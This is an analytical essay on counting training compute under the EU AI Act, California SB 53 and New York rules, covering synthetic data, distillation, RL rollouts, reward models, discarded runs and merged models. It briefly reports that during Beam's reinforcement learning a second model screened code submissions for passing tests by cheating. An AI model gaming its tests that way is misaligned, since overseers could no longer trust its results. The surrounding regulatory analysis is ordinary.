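Casper and colleagues suggest using the market value of compute to estimate how much an outside service used, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. Such estimates can be very rough. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for 100 billion generated tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price assumed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the same money would rent H800 chips for 500,000 chip-hours, enough for up to 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. But if the model has 100 billion active parameters, generating the tokens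 would take only about 2 × 10^22 operations. Low utilisation and the seller's other costs and profit could account for much of the difference, so the price is more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate.

A rough figure is often good enough when bought data accounts for a small part of the total compute. If a provider reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including 5 × 10^23 for bought data, the true figure for that data could be about six times as high before the error in the total exceeded 30%. But the true total would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a provider this close to the threshold should ask the seller for better information.

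### One dataset for several models

Companies can train several models on the same private dataset. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the data toward the total for a model "trained on" it and don't mention dividing that compute among models, so the full amount appears to count toward each model's total.

If the compute used to generate a dataset were divided among the models trained on it, a model could drop below the threshold without changing. For example, if generating the dataset took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the first model's total would include all of it until the company trained a second model on the data, and only half afterwards. Counting the full amount for each model avoids this, and the double counting is harmless because the threshold applies to each model separately. A model trained on a tenth of the kept data could reasonably include only a tenth of the generation compute,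 although the guidelines don't address this case.

### Filtering and rewriting human text

Developers also use models to improve text that people wrote. According to Epoch AI, the models assess the text's quality, filter it and add to it, for example by generating the reasoning steps for a basic mathematics problem.

Rewriting produces new text, so it is synthetic data generation even if the original came from a person. The model must read the original and write the new version, which takes roughly 4 · G operations per output token if both are about the same length. A model with 10 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to rewrite 5 trillion tokens.

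A filter produces only a score for each document, so the rule on synthetic data doesn't clearly apply. But the European Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and its list of exceptions doesn't include filtering. Since better data usually makes a better model, the safer reading is to count the compute used to run the filter, including on documents it rejects. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute as data preprocessing.

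Whether the compute used for filtering matters depends on the size of the filter model. A classifier with a billion parameters uses 10^23 FLOP to process 50 trillion tokens, which is 1% of the EU threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP for the same job, equal to the threshold.

### Whether synthetic data should count at all

Erben and colleagues recommend excluding from a model's training compute both the generation of reusable synthetic data and the training of the model that produced it. They compare this work to creating a dataset, because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it.

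They add that rejection sampling makes it impossible to assign a fixed amount of compute to each sample, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training, contains answers from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them haven't disclosed their compute.

These measurement problems mostly affect data that a developer gets from others. A developer that generates its own data knows which model it used and can log how many samples it produced, and its chip records already include the compute spent on rejected samples. The possibility of reusing the data doesn't justify excluding the compute that generated it. Developers also reuse pre-trained models, so the same reasoning would exclude pre-training compute, which nobody suggests.

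Casper and colleagues count dataset creation because they consider it integral to a model's development, even though it happens before the model's own training. They therefore wouldn't accept the comparison with dataset creation as a reason for an exemption.

The law is the biggest obstacle for Erben and colleagues, because Recital 111 names synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning and makes no exception for reusable data. They acknowledge that this tempers their recommendation. They also warn against treating data that a company generates differently from data it acquires, since the new model benefits from both. The European Commission mostly avoids that distinction by asking whether the data is public, although the recital's wording gives little support to its exemption for public data.

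### Distillation

Developers use the word "distillation" for two methods. In one, a student model learns from text that a teacher model generated, which is ordinary synthetic data. In the other, which Meta used for Llama 3.2 1B, the student learns to match the teacher's scores for every possible next token. The scores contain more information than the text because they also show which other tokens the teacher gave high scores.

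Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The student's training compute alone would therefore have been a poor indicator of its capabilities.

Producing the scores takes one forward pass of the teacher per token, which uses more compute than training the student if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. The table gives an example with a teacher of 400 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student of 40 billion, trained on 15 trillion.

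| Cost | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward the student in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Producing the teacher's scores | 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably |
| Training the student | 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |

The guidelines don't mention the scores, but they exempt only the compute used to train the teacher. Running the teacher contributes to the student's capabilities, so that compute should count under the general rule. The student in the example then has a total of 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. If the developer used scores for only a third of the tokens, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

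Whether the teacher's forward passes count toward the student's training compute is less clear when the two models train at the same time, which is called codistillation. A single forward pass of the teacher can serve both its own training and the student's, so a provider could argue that such passes are part of training the teacher and therefore exempt. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with a larger one, Behemoth, as their teacher, and Epoch AI notes that Meta codistilled at least one of them, Maverick.

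Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to produce the teacher's scores, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They class the scores as specific to one model, which doesn't fit well with their test. A teacher's scores for a fixed text don't depend on the student's current state, and a developer could store them and use them to train another student that has the same vocabulary. Scores like these would be reusable data under the logic they apply to synthetic text.

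The exemption for training the teacher leaves a gap. A company could train a very large teacher, never release it, and sell a student whose total training compute stays below 10^25 FLOP. The company might have no duties for the teacher, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission could still designate the student as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to recognize how capable the student was.

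Counting the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues propose, would close this gap, but every student of a teacher trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then exceed the threshold, even a billion-parameter model that runs on a phone. Neither rule measures a student's capabilities well. The exemption works less well the closer a student comes to matching its teacher.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its teacher

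Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate the danger of counting only a model's own training. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model from which V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues conclude that the actual cost of producing V3 was much greater.

DeepSeek's papers support only part of this. The V3 report confirms that the company distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3, and that this notably improved V3's reasoning. It also states that the published cost excludes earlier research and experiments. But the distillation happened during post-training, which used only about 0.2% of the chip-hours.

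*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3. If the teacher was built this way, the largest share of its compute went to V3's own pre-training, which the published figure already includes. The compute left out is mainly from the later training that turned the base model into a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That compute is worth counting, but it doesn't make the total much greater.

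The V3 report calls the teacher only "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" in its summary of the method, so the teacher could have been an earlier version with a different base, in which case the missing compute might be larger. Casper and colleagues also say that DeepSeek had not reported R1's development costs, but the R1 paper now cites a supplement that lists R1's total training cost.

If the teacher was built on V3-Base, adding the teacher's full training compute to V3's would count the same pre-training run twice. The V3 and R1 lines are hard to separate in any case, because DeepSeek also used V3 to judge pairs of answers when it trained a reward model for R1.

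## Reinforcement learning rollouts and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it has just written. The developer therefore uses compute to generate and score the text, as well as to train on it.

### One training step

At each step, the model generates several rollouts for each problem in a batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used 48 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per step.

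Once each answer has a score, the training software subtracts the average score for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

Some developers also run a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained, on the same text. They penalise the model being trained if its token probabilities drift too far from the reference model's. Khatri and colleagues omitted this step, as have several large projects.

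The table gives the compute each part uses, where P is the model's active parameter count and S is the scoring model's. In the example, P is 100 billion, S is 20 billion and the rollouts contain a trillion tokens.

| Part of the step | Operations per token | Example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 2P | 2 × 10^23 |
| Scoring them with a model | 2S | 4 × 10^22 |
| Running the reference model | 2P | 2 × 10^23 |
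| Updating the model | 6P | 6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^24 |

Applying 6PD to the tokens trained on gives only the fourth row, which is a little over half the total. If a program does the scoring and there is no reference model, the total compute is 8P per token, and 6PD still omits a quarter of it.

The gap grows when the developer discards rollouts. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, each answer's reward equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal. Khatri and colleagues discard such groups. If the developer in the example had to generate and score 4 trillion tokens to get 1 trillion worth training on, the total would be 1.76 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the 6PD estimate.

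Updating the model while it is still generating answers can add more compute. The generation software stores intermediate results for the tokens so far, and changing the parameters makes these results out of date. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum2's developers recompute them after every update by running the updated model over each unfinished answer again. Khatri and colleagues keep the old results, which avoids this extra compute. The EU guidelines let providers leave out recomputation that saves memory, but this recomputation serves a different purpose, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply.

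### Why rollouts take so many chip-hours

During an update, the whole rollout already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens with each weight it loads from memory. During generation, each token depends on the one before. *TIDE* (2026) explains that the chip has to load the full set of weights for every new token, so memory speed limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does.

Generating many answers at once makes better use of the chip, because the answers share each load of the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to load one byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations for each answer in progress, so keeping the chip's arithmetic units busy takes roughly 300 answers at once. Long answers can take up too much memory for that many to fit.

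The number of answers in progress also falls as the short ones finish, so utilisation changes throughout the rollout. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which 99% of requests finished within 30 seconds but the last took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, the chips were working on the last 1% of requests. *PipelineRL* (2025) models generation time as a sum over steps of h ÷ U(h), where h is the number of answers a chip still has in progress and U(h) is its utilisation at that number.

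As a result, generation takes a much larger share of time than of operations. In the simplest case above, it accounts for a quarter of the operations. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that it took 65% to 72% of the time in its tests. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports over 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

### What the hardware formula does with this

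The best public figures are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from AllenAI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the chip-hours for each stage of training. The operation counts below are estimates based on the paper's token counts for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the assumption that the developers trained on every generated token.

| Stage | H100-hours | Operations (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak |
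|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 6 trillion tokens | 1,050,287 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning: updates, 18.7 billion tokens | 27,400 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning: generation | 68,500 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.5% |

A developer who measured 31% utilisation in pre-training and applied it to the reinforcement learning chips would get 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for that stage, about 22 times the 4.8 × 10^21 in the table.

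The true gap is probably smaller. The generation figure works out at 76 tokens per second per chip, which is very slow, so the model may have generated many rollouts that were never used for training. But even if it generated ten times as many tokens as it trained on, the single utilisation figure would overstate the total almost sevenfold.

The chips doing the updates also had low utilisation because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, estimates that the 32-billion-parameter model took about five times as much compute for generation as for training. This ratio compares how long the chips were busy, and training may well have used more operations than generation. However, the report's own inputs, 20 groups of chips for generation and 8 for training, with the training chips idle 75% of the time, give a ratio of ten.

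Power readings wouldn't show that chips do far less arithmetic when generating text than in pre-training. Morrison and colleagues found that chips generating text drew about 600 watts each, close to the 620 to 649 watts of pre-training.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run also appears to have had low utilization. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 chip-hours. If they kept to their standard batch of 768 rollouts and limit of 16,384 tokens, the run took at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, not counting attention. That is less than 1% of what GB200 chips could do in that time at their 16-bit peak. Both projects suggest that Chen and colleagues used utilization rates that were far too high (35% and 56%) for reinforcement learning and for the scoring chips they listed separately.

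Faster generation can lower the hardware-based estimate of compute while raising the number of operations. In speculative decoding, a small model or a simple program guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The main model does extra work on wrong guesses but spends less time loading weights. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* reports that this made whole training steps up to 1.41 times as fast, with no visible change in accuracy. At that speedup, the hardware formula with a fixed utilisation would give 29% less compute for a run that probably used more operations.

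Number formats can also differ within a step. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes generating in 8-bit and training in 16-bit on the same 576 chips. The two phases alternate, so a developer can apply the right peak speed to each if the logs record when each phase started and stopped.

Hardware-based measurement can capture any technique, as Erben and colleagues argue, but for reinforcement learning the developer has to measure utilisation separately for generation, scoring and updates. Counting tokens is usually safer, because the software already tracks how many tokens it generated, scored and trained on, and the developer knows the size of each model.

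### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues use two cases to show how widely the compute required can vary. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched possible continuations before each move and trained its neural network to predict the moves the search selected.

Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training would miss about 99.8% of the compute. The ratio is about 540, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to the two that Erben and colleagues report.

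Erben and colleagues include all the compute used to generate self-play positions, because the positions came from the network's own play at that point in training and would lose much of their value for training a different model. This argument is weaker for language models, because other models can learn a lot from a good reasoning model's rollouts, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The same text could be a model-specific input when the model that generated it trains on it and reusable synthetic data when another model does. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate it only in the first case.

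The preference training of Tülu 405B was much cheaper. It used about 150 million tokens of answers written beforehand, and each token took six operations per parameter for training and two for the reference model:

8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The answers didn't change during training, so AllenAI could run the reference model once and store the results. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts are new at every step, so the reference model has to run again each time.

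The figure excludes the compute used to generate and score the answers. Generating all 150 million tokens with Tülu itself would have added only about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting any answers that AllenAI discarded.

### Whether rollouts count

Two rules in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines seem to cover rollouts, though the annex doesn't mention them. A model trained by reinforcement learning can't improve without rollouts, so they fall under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities. Rollouts are also text that a model generates and is then trained on, so they fit the rule on private synthetic data.

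The synthetic data rule includes discarded samples, so a provider should also count the groups in which every answer got the same score. These groups would be hard to classify as failed experiments, because the provider had to generate them to find the useful ones.

It is less clear whether rollouts count toward the 10^23 indicator, which covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A provider could argue that generating a rollout merely prepares data for an update. Erben and colleagues would reject this, since they treat rollouts as inputs that depend on the model's current state.

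The definition in California's SB 53 and New York's law mentions reinforcement learning without separating it into parts. The natural reading includes rollouts, because they are part of the method. A developer that counted only the compute used for updates would need a reason to treat most of the process as something other than reinforcement learning.

### Reward models

A reward model scores answers. Developers need one when no program can check the result, for example when the task is to write a clear summary. Some reward models process an answer and output a number. Others generate written reasoning first, which takes another 2S operations per token generated.

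Even when a program can check answers, a model may check them too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, a program tested the code that the Beam model wrote during reinforcement learning. Another model then checked the submissions that passed for signs of cheating, and those that had passed by cheating received a score of zero.

The guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to train reward models and value functions. A value function estimates how well an unfinished answer will score. Some reinforcement learning methods train one alongside the main model. Others don't need one because they compare each answer's score with the average for its group.

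The exemption doesn't mention running these models. A reward model's scores determine which answers the main model learns to prefer, so running it contributes to the main model's capabilities and should count under the general rule. The guidelines treat distillation similarly, exempting only the compute that trained the teacher. A provider could argue that the exemptions are only examples and that scoring belongs with the reward model's training, but it is safer to count the scoring.

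Erben and colleagues reach the same result for a reward model that doesn't change during training. They would count the training of both models when two models train together and depend on each other, an exception the guidelines don't include.

The exemption also applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". This is hard to reconcile with the rule that anything directly contributing to parameter updates should be included. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge answers and then has it judge its own rollouts. That training changed the parameters of the model the developer will release. Read literally, the exemption would let the developer leave that training out, but the general rule would require counting it. Counting it makes more sense, since the training may well have improved the released model.

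Epoch AI warns that leaving reward models out of training compute totals hides an important source of capability. OpenAI researchers credited much of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". A developer may generate and process millions of answers to build a reward model. Under the EU guidelines, only the compute used to run the reward model counts toward the main model's total, so a developer can use far more compute to build a better one without counting that compute.

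Scoring is also easy to miss in hardware records. The Mellum2 developers designed their scoring software so it could run on a separate cluster from training and generation. A developer that counted only the main cluster's chip-hours would leave out any scoring done elsewhere.

### Tools and simulated environments

Developers increasingly train models to act as agents that write and run programs, search the web or use other software. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes do no harm. Each rollout then contains both text the model generated and results from its tools.

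Processing tool output takes about 2P operations per token during generation. Training usually doesn't teach the model to predict this output, but it still passes through the model during an update. D should therefore include every token in the rollout, including those the model didn't generate.

The tools use very little compute unless they are AI models. Beam's developers ran about 110,000 rollouts at once for four weeks. If each rollout's sandbox had performed 10 billion operations per second throughout, the total would have been about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.1% of Beam's pre-training compute. A language model used as a tool, for example to play a customer or summarise search results, performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, like any other model.

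Building the environments may take more compute. For Beam, AI agents turned changes in software repositories into tasks, wrote tests for them and kept revising until the tests worked. Other agents tried to pass the tests with incorrect solutions, and the developers threw out tasks that failed these checks. The report doesn't give the compute for this work.

The EU's general rule seems to cover the compute used to prepare and check reinforcement learning tasks, since the tasks improve the model. The checks select training material, so they aren't purely diagnostic. Erben and colleagues would probably exclude the whole process, because the developer could reuse the tasks to train another model.

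### Training from user interactions

A developer can also train a model on its conversations with users, for example by rewarding answers that users accept. Such training may continue for as long as the product exists. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes it unclear what counts as a single training run and harder to determine when to notify the Commission.

Recital 111 of the AI Act covers work done "prior to deployment". Each update happens before the deployment of the version it produces, and the guidelines expect providers to track compute throughout a model's life, though a provider might argue that nothing after the first release counts. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 10^23 FLOP on updates every month. The total would reach 10^25 FLOP after ten months without another large training run. California's definition includes "subsequent" reinforcement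 learning and sets no end date.

The answers to users are harder to classify. The company would have generated them to provide its service even if it had no plan to train on them. But once it trains on them, they become private synthetic data and seem to count, including any it discards.

Taken literally, that could add much of the compute a company uses to serve customers to the total. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generated a trillion tokens a day, it would use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days. Under a more workable rule, the company would count the updates and any answers it generated specifically for training, but not those it generated for customers. The guidelines don't include this rule, so a provider that trains on user conversations should explain in its notification which answers it counted.

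### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 had probably used less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o. It also estimated that reasoning training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to its successor, o3.

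Leading closed developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so the later evidence comes from open models. The table compares chip-hours, which are easier to find than operation counts.

| Model | Report published | Reinforcement learning chip-hours as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | December 2025 | 9% |
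| Beam | November 2026 | At least 170% |

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimate that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training looks far too high. In that time, H800s could do at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, about 11% of the base model's pre-training compute. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would have had to run at more than 90% of their peak speed to reach a fifth.

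If the chips averaged 10% of their 16-bit peak, the stage took about 1% as many operations as pre-training. Developers would then not have to track it under a rule that exempts minor work, even if the exemption covered only work below 5%.

Beam is the first of the three models to use more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning and 6,144 chips for just under four weeks of pre-training. Beam generated over 100 million rollouts, and its scores were still improving when the run ended. The three models differ in developer and size, so they can't show how fast reinforcement learning's share is growing at the largest companies.

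Reinforcement learning's share of Beam's operations is much less certain, because Reflection's report gives no average rollout length. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. At 8P operations per token, 100 million rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens would add 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of pre-training. At 100,000 tokens each, which is possible for long agent tasks, they would add 56%. Reinforcement learning would match pre-training only if the average were about 180,000 tokens.

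The choice of method could determine how close such a model appears to the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the two stages total about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Applying the pre-training utilisation to all the reinforcement learning chips would instead give at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

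## Failed runs, merged models and models built on other models

Developers discard the results of much of their training, and often start a new model from existing weights. A compute count therefore needs one rule for training whose results were discarded and another for training done before the project began.

### Four kinds of discarded training

Before a large run, developers train many small models to compare designs and predict how a bigger model will perform. The weights of these small models don't go into the final model.

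An abandoned branch starts from the main model. A developer might copy a half-trained model, train one copy on more mathematics and the other on more code, and abandon the worse one.

Hardware faults waste work too. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume the run. When a chip fails, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. A developer that saves every 20 minutes loses an average of 10 minutes of work per failure.

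Sometimes training goes wrong even though the hardware is fine. The model's error may suddenly jump and stay high. Engineers then roll the run back to a checkpoint from before the jump, and often skip the data that seemed to cause it or make the parameter adjustments smaller. The chips did all the arithmetic in the abandoned stretch, but the rollback erased the resulting changes to the parameters.

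### Who counts experiments and branches

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues also exclude them. They see such experiments as advancing the field in general, like the earlier published work that a new model benefits from. That comparison fits less well when a company keeps its results secret, since only its own models benefit.

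Casper and colleagues would count this work, and they criticise the Forum's exclusion of it as a loophole. They consider the losing models an integral part of development when a developer trains several models with different setups and releases the best. They treat basic research that a company later uses in a model as a grey area.

The European Commission takes a middle position. Providers may leave out compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as a failed synthetic-data experiment or research that led to a more efficient training technique. This exclusion covers a small run that showed the team which settings to use, but not a branch whose weights end up in the final model.

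Picking the best of several full-size runs is a harder case. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases one. The Forum and Erben and colleagues would count 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The more natural reading of the Commission's guidelines is probably that the other three versions don't count. The company could argue that they only taught its staff which version was best. The Commission does count discarded synthetic data, because the developer needed it to select the best samples. By that reasoning, all four versions would count, but the guidelines apply it only to synthetic data.

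The words "learnt by humans" could also cause problems. If an AI agent tries a thousand training settings and applies the best one to the main run without anyone reading the results, no human has learnt anything. Read literally, the exception wouldn't cover those experiments, even though it would cover the same work done by an engineer.

### Rolled-back stretches fall between the rules

None of these four documents mentions rollbacks. The Forum's reason for excluding branches also applies to rollbacks, since nothing from the abandoned stretch of training survives. But the branches the Forum describes are experiments, while a rolled-back stretch was part of the main run.

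Erben and colleagues' rules conflict on whether to count the stretch. They include the compute of the final training run, which seems to cover it, but their basic test covers only updates to the parameters of the final model. The Commission's guidelines have a similar problem. They include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and the stretch did update parameters, but it contributed to the released model only through what the engineers learned from it. Only Casper and colleagues' rule clearly includes the stretch, because it counts all the compute a developer uses.

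| Discarded work | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Left out | Left out | May be left out if only people learnt from them | Count, though basic research is a grey area |
| Abandoned branches | Left out | Left out | May be left out if only people learnt from them | Count |
| Steps repeated after a hardware fault | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Count under the general rule |
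| Rolled-back stretches | Not mentioned, probably left out | Unclear | Unclear | Count under the general rule |

In practice, the estimation method may determine whether discarded training is counted. For a model with 100 billion active parameters whose final weights reflect 15 trillion tokens of training, the architecture formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer also rolled back stretches of training totalling 2 trillion tokens, a hardware-based estimate would include another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. Either figure would be within the Commission's 30% margin of the other.

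Steps repeated after a hardware fault raise the same question on a smaller scale. Meta had roughly one failure every three hours when training Llama 3. At that rate, repeating ten minutes of training after each failure would add less than 6% to training compute. The guidelines' exemption for recomputed activations doesn't cover these steps.

Leaving out both repeated steps and rolled-back stretches seems reasonable. The exemption would be hard to abuse, because a developer can only use it by giving up the weight updates from the excluded training. The excluded compute is also easy to calculate. Training logs normally record the step at which each restart resumed, so the developer can multiply the lost steps by the tokens per step and by 6P. The same argument doesn't apply to experiments, because a company can discard an experiment's weights and still keep most of the benefit.

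### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Around $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed the $1 billion was one year's share of a two-year schedule, so it counted $2 billion. A three-year schedule would raise the total to $6 billion but lower the share of final runs only from about 10% to 8%.

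The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, which is most of the total for final runs.

Newer figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

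| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2%. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs and therefore their share.

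These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix problems. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, its total operations would be nearly six times those of the final runs, rather than the ten times that spending suggests.

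Even so, the choice of rule can matter far more than the choice of estimation method. A final run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the EU threshold, but six times as much would exceed it. Regulators couldn't simply apply such a multiplier, because several models benefit from the same research and some of the remaining compute, such as that used to generate private synthetic data, already counts toward the EU threshold.

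### Merged models

Developers can also combine the weights of several models into one. The simplest method is checkpoint averaging, in which a developer averages each parameter across several checkpoints from one training run. Late in training, parameters tend to fluctuate around good values, so the average often works better on new data than any single checkpoint.

Checkpoint averaging hardly affects the compute count. Each checkpoint builds on the previous one, so Erben and colleagues count only the compute added between checkpoints, and the total equals the compute of the whole run. The averaging itself adds a negligible amount, about 10^12 operations for ten checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model.

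A developer can also merge models trained on different data, such as copies of one base model specialised in mathematics, coding and law. This is sometimes called a model soup. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and then add the compute that went into each branch:

C = B + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

B is the compute used to train the shared base, and each b is the further compute used for one branch. If the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three branches took 10^24, the merged model's total is:

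5 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding the totals for the three specialised models would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but would count the base three times. The European Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train the combined weights but don't mention shared bases. Since the developer trained this base only once, the Commission's rule should also give 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

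Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this sum can overstate what merging achieves, because capabilities don't grow in proportion to the compute of the merged models. They worry that counting all of that compute could discourage merging, a useful technique that some developers already use routinely.

The EU rules also give developers a reason to choose distillation over merging. Suppose each of the three branches took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Merging them would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer could instead train a fresh copy of the base on the outputs of the three specialised models (the teachers), and the result might be just as capable. The teachers' training would be exempt, so only the base, the teachers' forward passes and the student's own training would count. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens of teacher output, that comes to about 5.8 × 10^24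 FLOP.

### Ten models joined into one

The biggest disagreement is over how to count models that a developer combines into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues give the example of ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's total would be 10^26 FLOP, because it includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a model, for example as starting values. The Frontier Model Forum would also add up all the compute if the developer trains the parts further after combining them.

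Erben and colleagues compare the combined model to an ensemble, a system that sends each question to one of several models or picks the best of their answers. Because an ensemble changes no parameters and rarely does anything that no single member can do, Erben and colleagues don't add up its members' compute. The Forum likewise treats models that never trained together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, as separate.

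The comparison doesn't work well for a mixture of experts whose parts then train together, because joint training does change the parameters. It also conflicts with Erben and colleagues' own rule for merging. If a developer averages the weights of the three branches of 10^24 FLOP on a base of 5 × 10^24, the total is 8 × 10^24. If it keeps all three sets of weights as experts, the total before joint training is only 6 × 10^24, although the developer did the same training and kept more of the result. Erben and colleagues also add the totals when a developer trains language and image models separately and then combines them.

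They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this and chose the maximum because it was practical. The Commission's sum is the better rule for a threshold. It may overstate the capabilities of ten models that learnt much the same things, but it treats merging and joining alike and is harder to exploit. If all the experts start as copies of one model, that model's compute should still count only once.

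### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission's rule on existing weights has no exception for weights from other companies. If a developer downloads an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 10^24, the new model's cumulative total is 5 × 10^24. Under Casper and colleagues' exemption for free open resources, only the additional 10^24 would count.

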